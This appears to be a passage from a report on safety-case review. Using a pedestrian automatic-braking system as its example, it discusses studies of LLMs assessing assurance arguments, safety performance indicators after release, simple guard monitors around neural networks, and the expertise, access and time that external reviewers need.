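In the NASA critique *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) were unimpressed by the 14 works they found on language models and safety arguments. Eight of these reported testing whether the idea worked. In some tests, researchers asked a model about notation, although the answers are in online manuals. In others, they checked whether a model could reproduce what people had already written. In one of these, a model fully matched more than half of the human-written defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman point out that models in such tests may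 be repeating their training data and the examples were much smaller than real safety cases.

They conclude that no study had shown an ability that would carry over to a full safety argument. They also warn that supervising a model is a different task from reviewing a safety case, and that nobody knows how well people supervise models. A checklist of common doubts might help human reviewers as much as a model would.

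Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, points out that people are not very good at this work either. He thinks engineers must justify using AI for now, but may one day have to justify not using it. That seems fair, since it is useful to compare AI with human reviewers, who also miss a lot.

The models in these studies are much weaker than those available in late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of current models on safety cases. Claude's review of Anthropic's August risk report is a single case, so it can't show how many flaws a model misses.

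Two papers from 2026 address questions close to this one. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examines 171 defeaters, or doubts about an assurance argument, that an older model had written for a cruise control system and for the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored how clearly each defeater stated the flaw, its location and the reason for it, and their agreement ranged from slightly below chance to moderate. They gave the same score to the reasons in 42 of 75 cruise control defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the scores, and it averaged 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they trained it on defeaters the experts had agreed on, so it may not help with disputed ones. It also predicts only how clearly a defeater is stated, not whether it is right about the car.

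*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software security flaws in which some AI agents try to disprove each reported flaw, a different model criticises the reasoning, and a practical test determines the outcome. An early search without this method used more than 80 agents and found no flaws that were added to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A later search of a different program used about 15 agents and an early version of the method, and found two. The change of program and the operator's added experience may explain some of the improvement.

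A reviewer of the pedestrian brake could apply the practical test to a model's output. If the output includes a warning that a low sun will blind the camera, she can check it by running the network on images with a low sun, however reliable the model is in general. This won't work for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether 93% accuracy is safe enough. To measure what current models add, researchers could plant known flaws in real safety cases and count how many of them reviewers find with and without a model.

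### Checking the assumptions after release

A safety performance indicator is a measurement of a product in use that tests one claim or assumption in its safety case. If the measurement crosses a set limit, someone has to review that part of the argument again. These indicators address the fact that roads, people and software change, a weakness that no review before release can remove. The indicators below are examples for the pedestrian brake.

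| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger for a new review |
|---|---|---|
| The system operates only in clear daylight | Automatic braking in rain, darkness or low sun | Any such event |
| Road workers are rare | Their share of the pedestrians near the car | A higher share than the safety case assumes |
| The anomaly detector seldom rejects a real person | Rejected objects that turn out to be people when an engineer checks the images | A higher rate than the tests allowed |
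| Ghost braking is rare | Automatic braking with no pedestrian ahead | Clearly more events than the safety case predicts |

Large fleets make some of the predictions in a safety case easy to check. Suppose the predicted rate of ghost braking is one event per 100,000 km. If 10,000 cars each drive 1,000 km a month, the company should see about 100 events a month, and 200 would leave little doubt that the prediction was wrong. Ten test cars driving the same distance each would produce one event every ten months, so nobody would notice a doubling of the rate for years.

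Missed pedestrians are harder to count because the car has no record of a person it didn't detect. The company could collect recordings of moments when the driver braked hard and the system did nothing. This would catch only the misses that the driver noticed, so it wouldn't work for a driverless shuttle.

Recent proposals build this kind of checking into the safety case. Chen and colleagues make the period after deployment one of the three main parts of their template for self-driving cars, and Diemert's 2026 thesis, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, treats assurance as necessary during operation as well as before it. The outside team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case wanted it to state what behaviour would invalidate the argument. A reviewer could ask the company to state this for the brake before release, when it has no bad results to explain away.

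*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which concerns AI systems that act with some autonomy, warns that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable product and changes that people manage. If software changes too fast, engineers may be unable to keep the safety argument up to date by hand. A carmaker that retrained its network every week could easily have this problem.

Indicators can't reveal a flaw that nothing has triggered yet. The signalling system in Wales lost no speed limits for more than six years, so a count of lost limits would have stayed at zero until the failure. A company that sets its own indicator thresholds can set them too high, so an outside reviewer should approve the thresholds before release and receive the measurements directly.

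### A simple monitor around the network

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses designs in which a simpler, conventionally checked component guards the learned one, as the monitor does in Skoglund and colleagues' battery system. The safety argument then depends less on a network that the reviewer can't interpret.

For example, a guard could limit each automatic braking to half a second. If full braking slows the car by 8 m/s per second, braking for a nonexistent obstacle at 70 km/h would slow it to about 56 km/h instead of stopping it in the road. To accept this part of the argument, the reviewer would need to check the timer and the braking hardware, but would not need to understand why the network mistook a shadow for a person.

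The same limit also applies when the pedestrian is real. The car needs about 2.4 seconds of full braking to stop from 70 km/h, so something has to lift the limit when a person is ahead. Radar can confirm that an object is there, but not that it is a person. To confirm that, the guard probably needs its own learned perception, so the reviewer would again have to assess a network.

A second network that guards the first may also fail in the same situations. Suppose the main network misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians and the guard misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person about once in 100,000 encounters. But if they learned from similar images, the guard might miss half of the people the main network misses, and both would then miss the same person once in 2,000 encounters.

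Bloomfield and Rushby's remedies include diversity, several layers of defence and "micro-ODDs", which divide the operational design domain into much smaller sets of conditions. A company might use different sensors for the two networks, or gather separate evidence for dry roads in full daylight and for wet roads at dusk. With micro-ODDs, the car has to recognise which conditions it is in, and that may also require learned perception.

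The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case argue that testing a system whose workings nobody can inspect is not enough for a high-risk decision. Their reasoning supports using guards, but this support isn't fully independent because Bloomfield was one of the reviewers. A guard can also add its own failures, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did with the road worker.

### Competence, access and time

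All these changes need reviewers with enough expertise and access to apply them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives the most detailed recent advice. Its six reviewers had experience in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and testing AI models, and they expect most successful teams to need a similar mix. Some of the six had not worked on a safety case before. The table applies some of the reviewers' requests to the pedestrian brake.

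| What reviewers should receive | For the pedestrian brake |
|---|---|
| The decision that the safety case supports | Whether it is for trials on a closed track or for sale to the public |
| A description of the system and its surroundings | How the radar, network, anomaly detector and driver work together, and on which roads |
| The hazard analysis and the requirements that follow from it | Why missed pedestrians and ghost braking are the only hazards |
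| How long the safety case remains valid | Whether it expires when the team retrains the network |
| The developer's view of the weakest parts | Perhaps the spheres and cones |

A reviewer of a learned component should also get a runnable copy of the network, the training images, and a record of how many versions the team tested on each set of images.

Barrett and colleagues advise developers with confidential evidence to say that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. They think reviewers should get more access when the risk is higher. Carmakers could follow this advice more easily than AI developers, because carmakers already share confidential designs with suppliers.

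Reviewers should also do some of the analysis themselves before they read the developer's version. Barrett and colleagues recommend this for identifying how harm could occur, estimating the level of risk and finding the weakest parts of the argument. They suggest that each reviewer work alone before the group discusses the results. This takes longer, but it makes the team less likely to adopt the assumptions of the developer or of its own most confident member. Nobody has measured how many more flaws reviewers find this way.

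More technical training would help reviewers catch some weaknesses, but not all. A reviewer needs to know a lot about cameras and training data to judge whether artificial rain is a fair substitute for real rain, but finding the problem with SMIRK's road worker only required reading the tables patiently.

The DeepMind review took four person-months and included only one round of comments. Barrett and colleagues expect developers under commercial pressure to want something quicker, but leave open whether that is possible. A carmaker could fit such a review into the development of a new car model, but not into monthly retraining. It would have to save the full review for major changes and for cases where an indicator passes its limit, and rely on a fixed set of held-back tests for the rest.
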